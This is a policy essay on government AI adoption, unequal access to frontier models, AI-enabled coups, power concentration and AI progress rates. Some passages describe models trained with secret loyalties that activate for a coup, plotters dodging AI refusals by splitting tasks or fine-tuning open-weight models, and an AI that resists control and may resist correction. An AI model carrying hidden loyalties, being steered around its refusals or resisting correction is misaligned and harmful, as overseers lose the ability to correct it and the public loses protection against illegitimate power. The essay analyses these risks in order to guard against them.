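A government's testing institute can have a frontier model long before the officials who run hospitals or negotiate treaties do. In *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies and found that 37 percent had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes. Seventy percent called a lack of skills a barrier. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. These counts don't show whether AI changed any important decision.

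Procurement causes much of the delay. Before an American agency can use an online service, the service generally has to pass a federal security review, which has often taken more than a year. The agency may also have to request money long before it knows which model it will want. Old computer systems add to the delay because an AI may be unable to read the records they hold. In 2024, British officials classed about 28 percent of central government systems as "legacy", meaning outdated. Governments also struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay people who could fix these systems.

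Officials have legal duties that most companies don't. They may have to explain a decision to the person it affects, keep records for the courts and treat similar cases alike. These rules slow adoption but also prevent harm. From 2015 Australia used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to calculate whether welfare recipients owed money. It unlawfully averaged people's yearly income and wrongly demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people. Any competent lawyer or accountant could have questioned that simple arithmetic, but a frontier model's reasoning would be much harder to check.

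In *The AI Adoption Gap* (Forethought, 2025), Lizka Vaintrob warns that the US government could adopt AI too slowly or too hastily. If it falls far behind companies, it may be unable to respond to emergencies that AI causes or to oversee the people who build AI. It might then adopt AI in a rush during a crisis, when officials have least time to check it. But hasty adoption now could put unsafe systems into important roles, or let outsiders influence what the government does. She therefore favours steady investment in skills, procurement and secure systems before a crisis.

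The same delay leaves an agency further behind when AI improves faster. Suppose an agency takes a year to approve each new model, while a company uses the newest one immediately. If the length of the longest task AI can complete doubles every year, the agency's AI can handle tasks only half as long as the company's can. If that length doubles every four months, the agency's AI can handle tasks only an eighth as long.

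Government agencies need more than the newest model to benefit from AI. FedScoop reports that US agencies can now get Claude Fable 5.1 directly from Anthropic, but Carlson, an Anthropic representative, said some organisations were not yet ready for its full capabilities and emphasised training. Even a popular tool may achieve little. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But when one department evaluated its own trial of the same product, it found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

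### Who gets left out

Giving more defenders early access protects more systems but makes leaks more likely. Suppose each partner has a 0.1 percent chance per month of letting an outsider use the model or see its findings. With 50 partners for two months, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent. With 200 partners for six months, it is about 70 percent. If a password is stolen, the developer can limit the damage by closing the account, because the model stays on the developer's own computers, but it can't take back a leaked list of unfixed flaws.

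Secrets held by governments can leak too. The NSA secretly used a flaw in Windows for years, and reportedly told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its attack tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the tool appeared online. Many organisations had still not installed the fix in May, when criminals or spies used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital and other health trusts in England. If the NSA gets a first look at flaws that AI discovers, a rule about how soon it must tell the people who can fix them would reduce this danger.

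Early access can also make large companies stronger. The partners on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Starting with them makes sense because many people depend on their products. But a security company that gets the best model months before its competitors can use it to win customers from them. Anthropic also has an interest in these choices, because Amazon is one of its largest investors.

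O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that big companies build their products on open-source software whose maintainers have no budget for security contracts. Those maintainers may face a flood of AI-generated reports without the AI that could help them handle it. Anthropic and OpenAI both scan open-source projects for free, which partly answers this objection, but the backlog shows that maintainers also need help with the fixes. An AI developer could give them early access, pay for their time, and have its model draft and test a patch for each flaw before reporting it.

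Foreign defenders have less control over their access, because an American developer can't promise them access that the US government may forbid. Excluding them makes Americans less safe too, since a hospital in Kenya may run the same software as one in Ohio, and a break-in at either can spread to the other. Countries that can't rely on American models also have a reason to build their own or use Chinese ones, which would make it harder to keep dangerous abilities in a few hands. Governments could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance which foreign hospitals, power suppliers and software maintainers would keep access during a dispute.

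Even a fair selection process can admit people who will misuse the model. An identity check can confirm that an applicant works for a water company or an intelligence agency, but not how they will use the model.

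## Whose intentions would aligned AI serve?

Checks on users would matter less if a model could recognise a bad purpose and refuse to serve it. A purely intent-aligned model would serve it anyway, so its effect on society depends on who its operators are and whether anyone can hold them to account.

### The power of an obedient AI

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that intent-aligned general AI would create catastrophic risks, because an AI that thinks far better than people gives great power to whoever it obeys. The first operators might use it well, for example to reduce poverty, but they could be corrupted by power or replaced by worse people. Friederich thinks someone would almost certainly use the AI to escape the remaining limits on their power.

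He describes several ways this could end in catastrophe. An operator could use the AI as a weapon more versatile than a nuclear arsenal. A dictator could use it to watch every citizen, defeat foreign rivals and perhaps live much longer, delaying the struggle to succeed him. A dictator might also leave more and more decisions to the AI because it handles threats better, and eventually be unable to regain control of them.

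Friederich uses Bostrom's distinction between transition risks and state risks to compare these dangers with misalignment. Misaligned AI is mainly a transition risk, which may be high at first but almost disappears once people know how to align AI. Aligned AI creates a state risk, which lasts as long as the AI exists. Even a small yearly risk adds up unless people keep reducing it, as with the danger of many people having powerful AI. Coups have become very rare in rich democracies, so people can reduce such risks. But coups are rare partly because they need the help of soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace.

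Friederich doubts that ordinary safeguards would be enough. A country could reserve the most powerful AI for elected leaders and set strict rules for its use, but the AI would still obey a leader who broke the rules. Several operators might keep one another in check, as nuclear powers do. But nuclear deterrence works partly because nuclear attacks are obvious, whereas an AI attack could be secret and easy to deny.

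Suppose developers first learn to align AI with individual operators and plan to align it with society's democratically chosen values later. An argument from an online forum is that the operators would have a reason to block the second step, because by then they would be much more powerful than everyone else and it would take that power away. Their advantage would keep growing while they blocked it. This is a problem for Herd's plan to use intent alignment as a stepping stone, since the people in control would have to give up control at the end.

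The argument is less useful for deciding what to do instead. Aligning AI with society would probably require many of the same techniques, because developers would still have to get an AI to pursue the goal they chose. The operator could also be an institution that acts only when several people agree, so intent alignment need not mean loyalty to one person. But someone would have to set up such an institution before any one person had enough power to refuse it.

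### Rulers who need nobody's help

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could remove this kind of obstacle. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally until they could help with a coup. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is excellent at hacking, strategy and weapons design, like having a huge staff of experts that nobody else knew about.

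Plotters could make a coup easier by replacing only part of an army with obedient machines. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent. If machines that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, the chance rises to about 59 percent.

Real commanders watch one another, and Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side. A small force of completely reliable machines could therefore help plotters even more than the calculation suggests, because it would convince human officers that the coup would succeed. Replacing civilian officials with obedient AI would also help plotters, since the AI would not resign in protest or warn a journalist.

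In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader are less likely, at about 8 percent in total, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government.

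These numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the ranking of the routes is more useful than the total. If the ranking is right, putting AI companies under tighter government control could increase a larger risk than the one it reduces.

### Losing influence without a coup

If institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, and AI reduces that dependence, people could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Some states that live on oil revenue already illustrate the risk, because their rulers can pay the police without relying on citizens' taxes. Norway has remained a healthy democracy despite its oil, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs Norwegians to run the country.

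Perfectly obedient AI could cause people everywhere to lose their bargaining power, even if nobody intends it. A company that replaces its staff with AI gets what its owners want, and so does a ministry that replaces its clerks.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that not everyone would lose power, because people would still own the companies and machines. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to these owners, and if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would be few enough to agree on a response. Davidson therefore expects a small elite to end up with power. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe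 caused by misalignment.

Kulveit replied that ownership and taxes depend on a state that enforces them, so people without wages would depend on the state more than they do now. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing to fall back on. He also doubts that formal power would continue to give people real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, for example, but the king has little say in how the government spends the money.

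Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. If it served the president personally, a republic would be turning into a dictatorship. Davidson's elite would survive more easily in the second case, but that offers little reassurance to people outside it.

One commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were both executed after trying to overrule their parliaments. *Why do we need social singularity?* also expects open conflict, and criticises the theory for including feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it. People act on what they expect, just as depositors can ruin a healthy bank because they think it is about to fail, so they might resist long before AI had replaced most of them.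 Resistance would work best then, because a strike only hurts an employer who still needs workers.

If people miss that chance, they may have to rely on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them, and finds that cooperation between the two ends. The paper compares this to the fall in the number of American horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. By the same reasoning, if the AI obeys a few people, everyone else would depend on how much those few care about them.

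A simplified version shows why goodwill might not be enough. Suppose a piece of land is worth *a* to its owners if AI uses it, and *h* if other people live and work on it. The other people gain *b* from using it, and the owners value each unit of that gain at *α* units of their own. The owners will let people use the land if

*h* + *αb* ≥ *a*.

Let *h* be 2 and *b* be 10. If *a* is 1, people keep the land even if the owners care nothing for them. If AI improves and *a* rises to 10, *α* has to be at least 0.8 for people to keep the land. If *a* rises to 20, *α* has to be at least 1.8, so the owners would have to care more about other people's gains than about their own. The paper finds that the required level of care can stay moderate if people become more productive as fast as AI becomes more capable. Laws could also protect people, but only if someone enforced them, and that protection would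 depend on what the enforcer wanted.

### Who has access in late 2026

Access to the best AI is already unequal. AI companies can use their own models before anyone else, and OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find the recent weaknesses in encryption. Chosen organisations get access next. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that only they can use Claude Mythos 5.2, while the public gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with added safeguards. The wait for a public version can be short, as it was for Fable 5.

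Some customers can afford to use the same model much more than others. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the new models cost $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they read and $40 per million they write, 20 percent less than the previous version. A company with $40 million can therefore buy a trillion tokens of writing, a million times what a person can buy with $40. Customers can also pay double to get answers up to 2.5 times faster.

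Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are a few months behind proprietary models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap is larger for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best proprietary models had six to seven months earlier.

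A lag of a few months can leave open models considerably less capable than closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months, during which the length of task that closed models can complete grows by a factor of 1.74. If that length doubled every two months, it would grow by a factor of about 4.6 over the same lag. The gap between open models and those that companies use only internally is presumably larger.

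Access to AI differs between countries partly because of money. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the country's population would predict, while people in Nigeria used it a fifth as much as predicted. Access also depends on politics. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes much of the world as dependent on the whims of the US government. Foreign customers experienced this dependence in June, when they lost access to Anthropic's newest models.

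After the US government lifted the restrictions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic decides what Fable will refuse, and the US government can decide whether a paying customer in Brazil may use it at all, even though she may think of herself as the operator. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes governments, including those of the United States and China, seeking more control over who may use frontier models and for what.

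Winter-Levy expects exclusion to be worst if AI improves quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives. The United States would then have both a reason and the ability to restrict access. Other countries could protect themselves by supplying something American developers need, as the Netherlands does with the machines that print advanced chips, but most have nothing comparable to offer.

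The public has limited means of holding AI companies to account. California's 2025 law makes large developers disclose some information, but federal policy relies more on trust. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and makes no public authority responsible for receiving reports or imposing penalties.

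### Limits on operators

Giving more people access to powerful AI would make it harder for a small group to gain a secret advantage, but giving everyone access would include terrorists. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore favour sharing dangerous capabilities among several institutions that can check one another. For example, a parliament and the courts could have AI as good as the president's. This would help them uncover a plot, but a court still couldn't stop an army of drones that obeyed the plotters.

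The AI controlling the drones might refuse. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, a statement of principles that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude should not help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic reasons that such seizures used to need the cooperation of many people, who could block them by refusing, and that an AI's refusal could do the same.

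An AI that refuses its operator's order is no longer purely intent-aligned, unless the developer who wanted it to refuse counts as the real operator. In that case, the public would depend on the developer's intentions, and the developer could train a different model for an army or for itself.

AI refusals are also easier to get around than those of human officers. Plotters could divide their plan into harmless-looking tasks, such as scheduling and transport, or train an open-weight model further so that it no longer refuses. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so in the example with 20 commanders, a trick that worked on one of the 15 machines would probably work on all of them.

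It can also be hard to recognise an illegitimate order. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it, while Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers surrounded the building. An AI that followed only the letter of the law might have accepted the result. But refusing too readily could also be dangerous, for example if an elected government needed the AI's help to stop a coup. Refusing is still safer than intervening, because an AI that acted against its operators whenever it judged them illegitimate would itself hold a great deal of power.

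Publishing an AI's principles lets outsiders compare them with its behaviour and notice when a company changes them. But it doesn't prove that the AI follows them, and an AI with a secret loyalty could have admirable published principles. To check for such a loyalty, independent auditors would have to examine the model and how the company trained it.

Friederich goes further and proposes building AI that is not intent-aligned at all. It would support human welfare and rights but resist anyone who tried to take control of it, somewhat as a constitutional court does. He also compares it to universities, whose norms of scepticism and impartiality help them resist powerful people. He thinks societies may have to choose this kind of AI before intent-aligned AI exists, because the operators of intent-aligned AI would be unwilling to give it up afterwards. However, an AI able to resist every would-be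 dictator might also resist people trying to correct its mistakes, and Friederich accepts that nobody can predict all the preferences it would develop.

Someone therefore has to be able to change an AI's principles, but nobody should be able to do it alone. Many countries protect their constitutions by requiring more than one body to approve an amendment. A similar rule could require the developer, a regulator and a court to agree before anyone retrained one of the most powerful models. Corrections would take longer, but a president or chief executive who wanted a more obedient AI would again need other people's help.

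## Would the help arrive in time?

Deferral means leaving a problem to be solved later with the help of more capable aligned AI. It works only if the help arrives before the problem's deadline, and many of the remaining problems have one. For example, a rule requiring several bodies to agree to any retraining of a powerful AI has to be in place before one person is strong enough to block the rule.

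### When deferral makes sense

Sometimes it is right to defer a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new medicines by hand. If AI will soon make the search much faster, extra work today mainly helps patients who need a medicine before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also mostly leave nanotechnology for later, because it will probably arrive when much better AI is available to help.

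Leaving a problem for future AI to solve fails when the problem arises before the AI that could solve it. For example, someone might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Superintelligence might later be able to restore the balance of power, but it would belong to the person who had seized control. People can sometimes postpone a problem until more capable AI is available. If countries agreed to a temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, they could get superintelligent advice on how to divide up space before anyone claimed it.

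Other problems arise late, but people have to prepare for them early, partly because early decisions set precedents. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these norms could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement has lasted nearly 60 years.

Superintelligent help could also come too late because countries may still need years to negotiate a treaty or build an institution. The president in office when superintelligence arrives may have won an election years earlier, when few voters were thinking about AI. Some people also have influence now that they will lose. For example, machine-learning researchers can refuse to work for a reckless company, but this will achieve little once AI can do their jobs.

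Some agreements are easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have a 50 percent chance of being first to superintelligence, and the winner can take everything. They could agree that the winner will give the loser 20 percent. If the value of a share to a country is the square root of that share, 80 percent is worth 0.89 and 20 percent is worth 0.45. Each country then expects 0.67 with the agreement and 0.5 without it, so both should sign. The winner would get 1 by keeping everything and only 0.89 by sharing, so the countries would need a way to hold it to its promise. In this example, a country stops wanting the agreement once it thinks its chance of winning is above about 81 percent, so the opportunity can disappear well before the race ends.

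MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people can make the help come sooner by collecting training data or by getting secure AI systems approved for government use. They say people can also set standards for how AI advisers behave, such as whether an adviser will help a politician pursue narrow self-interest. And people can push for wider access, so that superintelligent advice doesn't go only to a few company leaders.

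### The sweet spot

If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for slowing it in the "sweet spot", when AI is very useful but can't yet disempower humanity. Slowing down earlier would leave them with weaker AI help, while waiting longer would mean working with AI that could take over.

He describes three ways they could miss this chance. There may be no sweet spot, because AI becomes dangerous as soon as it becomes very useful, or even before. AI may improve so quickly that the sweet spot ends before anyone can use it. Or AI may have the necessary abilities, but people may be unable to draw them out. For example, a model might be able to design an excellent treaty but write a mediocre one, because its developers couldn't tell the difference well enough to train it.

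An intent-aligned AI wouldn't take over for its own purposes, but it could help its operator take over. For the remaining problems, the sweet spot therefore ends when AI can help a small group overpower everyone else.

Suppose AI can help greatly with treaties once it can do tasks that take a person a month, and can help a small group seize power once it can do tasks that take a year. Between those two points, task length would grow by a factor of 12, or about 3.6 doublings. If it doubled every 3.6 months, AI could help with treaties for about 13 months before it could help with a coup. Stronger protections against coups would lengthen this period by raising the level of capability that plotters need.

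Carlsmith's practical worries apply here too. AI may gain the abilities needed for safety work much later than those needed to automate capabilities research, and companies and governments may invest too little in using AI for safety work. Planning to leave problems to AI could worsen this by making people complacent about how much they still have to do.

### How fast AI is improving

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

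These are largely software tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human completion times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might be much faster. The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

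AI does less well on the work that companies give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

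*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares such figures with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. The tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time were 33 times as long in the extrapolation as in real work for OpenAI's models, and 41 times as long for Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI improved equally fast at both kinds of task, its performance at real work would lag by only about 18 months. But Naam also finds that AI is improving more slowly at real work, in which case the gap will keep growing.

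Developers differ on how much AI is speeding up their own progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's internal data. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times their historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8) and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this conclusion.

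In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October report relied on measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, though it may already be out of date.

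Even if AI research has sped up, it may not keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit progress later.

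### Does AI speed up capabilities research most?

Cotra expected AI to lag in policy, negotiation and philosophy, where developers can't easily check its work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI progress have clearly accelerated, but warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

METR's recent tests support this warning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their judgement is improving. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year ago were clearly below it.

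Capabilities research needs judgement too, which may reduce its advantage. OpenAI's researchers complained to the company about their agents' poor research judgement. OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The size of the gap matters less if AI improves at the same rate in every kind of work. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, but expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for policy work is a hundredth of the horizon for software, and both double every 3.6 months, policy work would be about two years behind. By the time AI could help much with treaties, it would already have been transforming software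 for those two years.

People may be the slowest part of policy work. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration in technology to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Better advice would help people use that time well, but they would still have to read it, argue about it and decide.

### A law that takes years

Suppose a law takes 24 months from proposal to taking effect. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task AI can complete would double 6.7 times in that period, roughly a hundredfold increase. If legislators wrote the law with 27-hour tasks in mind, it would take effect when AI could do tasks that take a person more than a year of full-time work. A doubling time 10 percent longer or shorter would make the increase 67-fold or 170-fold.

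This doesn't mean AI would be a hundred times more dangerous, or that each tenfold increase would be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

The European Union's AI Act has taken much longer than 24 months. The Act permits "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, but imposes stricter duties on it than on any other use it permits.

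| Step | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the law | 21 April 2021 | – |
| Parliament and member states agree on a text | 9 December 2023 | 2 years 7 months |
| Law enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Original date for most high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Postponed date for most high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
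| Postponed date for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

Most high-risk duties were postponed by 16 months, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of tasks AI can complete would double 4.4 times in that period, or grow about 22-fold.

The EU can move faster when it wants to. The amendment that postponed these duties entered into force about eight months after it was proposed, and six days before most of the duties would have begun. It also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban began to apply about four months later. Slow procedures therefore explain only part of the Act's timetable, which also depended on how much governments wanted the rules and how much work companies would need to do to comply.

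Taking longer also had a benefit. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose AI models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating, and the final law included such rules. If the EU had passed the original proposal within a year, it would have had to amend the law almost immediately.

### Which delays to keep

AI can also speed up some of the work of institutions. It can draft laws, summarise thousands of consultation responses, find conflicts with existing rules and help write technical standards. But if drafting and analysis take 10 of a law's 24 months, and AI makes them ten times faster, the law still takes 15 months. That is long enough for an 18-fold increase in task length. To save much more time, legislators would have to shorten the votes, consultations and preparation periods that make up the other 14 months.

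Some of those delays protect nobody, such as when an official waits months for permission to use a secure AI system or for an old database to produce a record. Late technical standards are mostly a delay of this kind, since more staff and AI help could have produced them sooner.

Other delays are deliberate safeguards. Public notice gives people time to find mistakes in a proposal and object to it. AI could reduce the time they need, because a small charity with a good model might analyse a long proposal in a day. The 15 days' notice for the FDA's vaccine meeting could perhaps be shorter if everyone affected had such help. But if only the government and large companies had it, a shorter notice period would mainly stop everyone else from objecting in time.

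Some safeguards work only because time passes. Sweden's parliament has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters can remove legislators who supported a bad one. AI can't speed up this process without defeating its purpose. Court review and legislative debate also give people time to change their minds or organise opposition. A government that wanted to abolish these safeguards could use the speed of AI as an excuse.

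Institutions can keep these safeguards and still respond quickly if they decide in advance who may act in an emergency. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the constitution already required him to lift it if a majority of parliament demanded it. About two and a half hours after the declaration, legislators voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

A law on AI could work similarly. Legislators could debate emergency measures at normal speed, then have them take effect only when AI reached a specified level. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means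 doing most of a task under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A law would therefore need a stricter definition and an independent body to apply it. But if the trend continues, AI could reach a threshold of one half before most parliaments had finished debating how to respond.

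## How could we tell that AI is making civilization more competent?

Finding out whether AI makes civilization more competent means comparing people's decisions with the ones they would have made without AI. That is harder than measuring AI's capabilities, as a parliament would have to do if it wanted emergency rules to take effect once AI reached a certain level.

### Inputs, decisions and outcomes

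A health ministry might buy an AI to read clinic reports. That purchase is an input. If the AI leads the ministry to send cholera vaccines two weeks sooner, it has changed a decision, and if fewer people fall ill as a result, it has also improved an outcome.

Governments mostly measure their adoption of AI rather than its effects. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries used AI in at least one area of government, but only 10 reported measuring its impact. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), US agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69 percent more than the year before. Of the uses with a reported status, nearly 60 percent were still pilots or not yet deployed.

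Spending on AI and benchmark scores could both rise even if officials ignored everything AI told them. A ministry can pay for an AI that nobody consults, and a benchmark measures only what a model can do when asked the right question.

Time savings are a little more informative, but an office can also make bad decisions faster. *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims* (Eichler, 2026) reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that most studies of AI in the public sector look narrowly at savings of time or money. The Beeck Center at Georgetown University gives the example of an AI that catches more benefit fraud but also wrongly cuts off people who are entitled to help, a harm that the fraud figures alone would not show.

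### A preparedness score meets a pandemic

Some indices are meant to measure competence directly, and COVID-19 soon tested one of them. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first and Britain second, and both later had very high death tolls.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries, adjusting for differences such as age and income. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of the index and found that results varied with the outcome each study used.

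| Outcome | Higher scores, better results | No clear link | Higher scores, worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 3 studies | 8 | 2 |
| Spread of the virus | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Deaths among confirmed cases | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Deaths in the population | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Recovery or vaccination | 1 | 3 | 1 |

One study of deaths counts twice because its result reversed during the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a similar reversal in Europe. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52), but by July 2021 they had fewer (−0.55).

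Defenders of the index argue that well-prepared countries looked worse because they counted better. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that rich countries recorded about 28 percent of their infections and sub-Saharan Africa less than 0.5 percent. After correcting for this undercounting and for income, the paper finds that each 10 percent increase in a country's score was associated with 13.5 percent fewer infections in the first 100 days and, after a further correction for age, 15.7 percent fewer deaths. One co-author helped create the index, but the undercounting is real.

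Excess deaths, those above the number expected from earlier years, avoid much of the counting problem. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone, so the index seems to have measured general wealth and institutional strength more than preparedness. The study also used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out after most of these deaths, so the result doesn't show that the index could have predicted them.

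Indices need to be checked against events even when they agree with each other. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compares the GHS Index with the World Health Organization's evaluations. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82, but both were poorly correlated with deaths.

### Trust surveys and newer proposals

Trust was a better predictor of infection rates. Bollyky and colleagues also tested measures of governance and found lower infection rates where people trusted their government and one another, and where there was less corruption. If the link is causal, raising every country's trust between people to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40 percent of infections. *A practical agenda for incorporating trust into pandemic preparedness and response* calls trust the best explanation for the differences between otherwise similar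 countries.

Trust would still be a poor measure of AI's effect. A government could use persuasive AI to win trust it didn't deserve, and the survey results would improve. Trust can also fall for good reasons, as it did when mobile internet exposed corruption.

Since 2025, researchers have proposed measures designed for AI. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) combine indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI-related risks, how well it could cope with a shock and how well it is adapting. When they tried the framework on Australia, their main difficulty was that they had no baseline for how much resilience would be enough. They also used the GHS Index for biological risks, so the doubts about that index's record apply to that part of the framework too.

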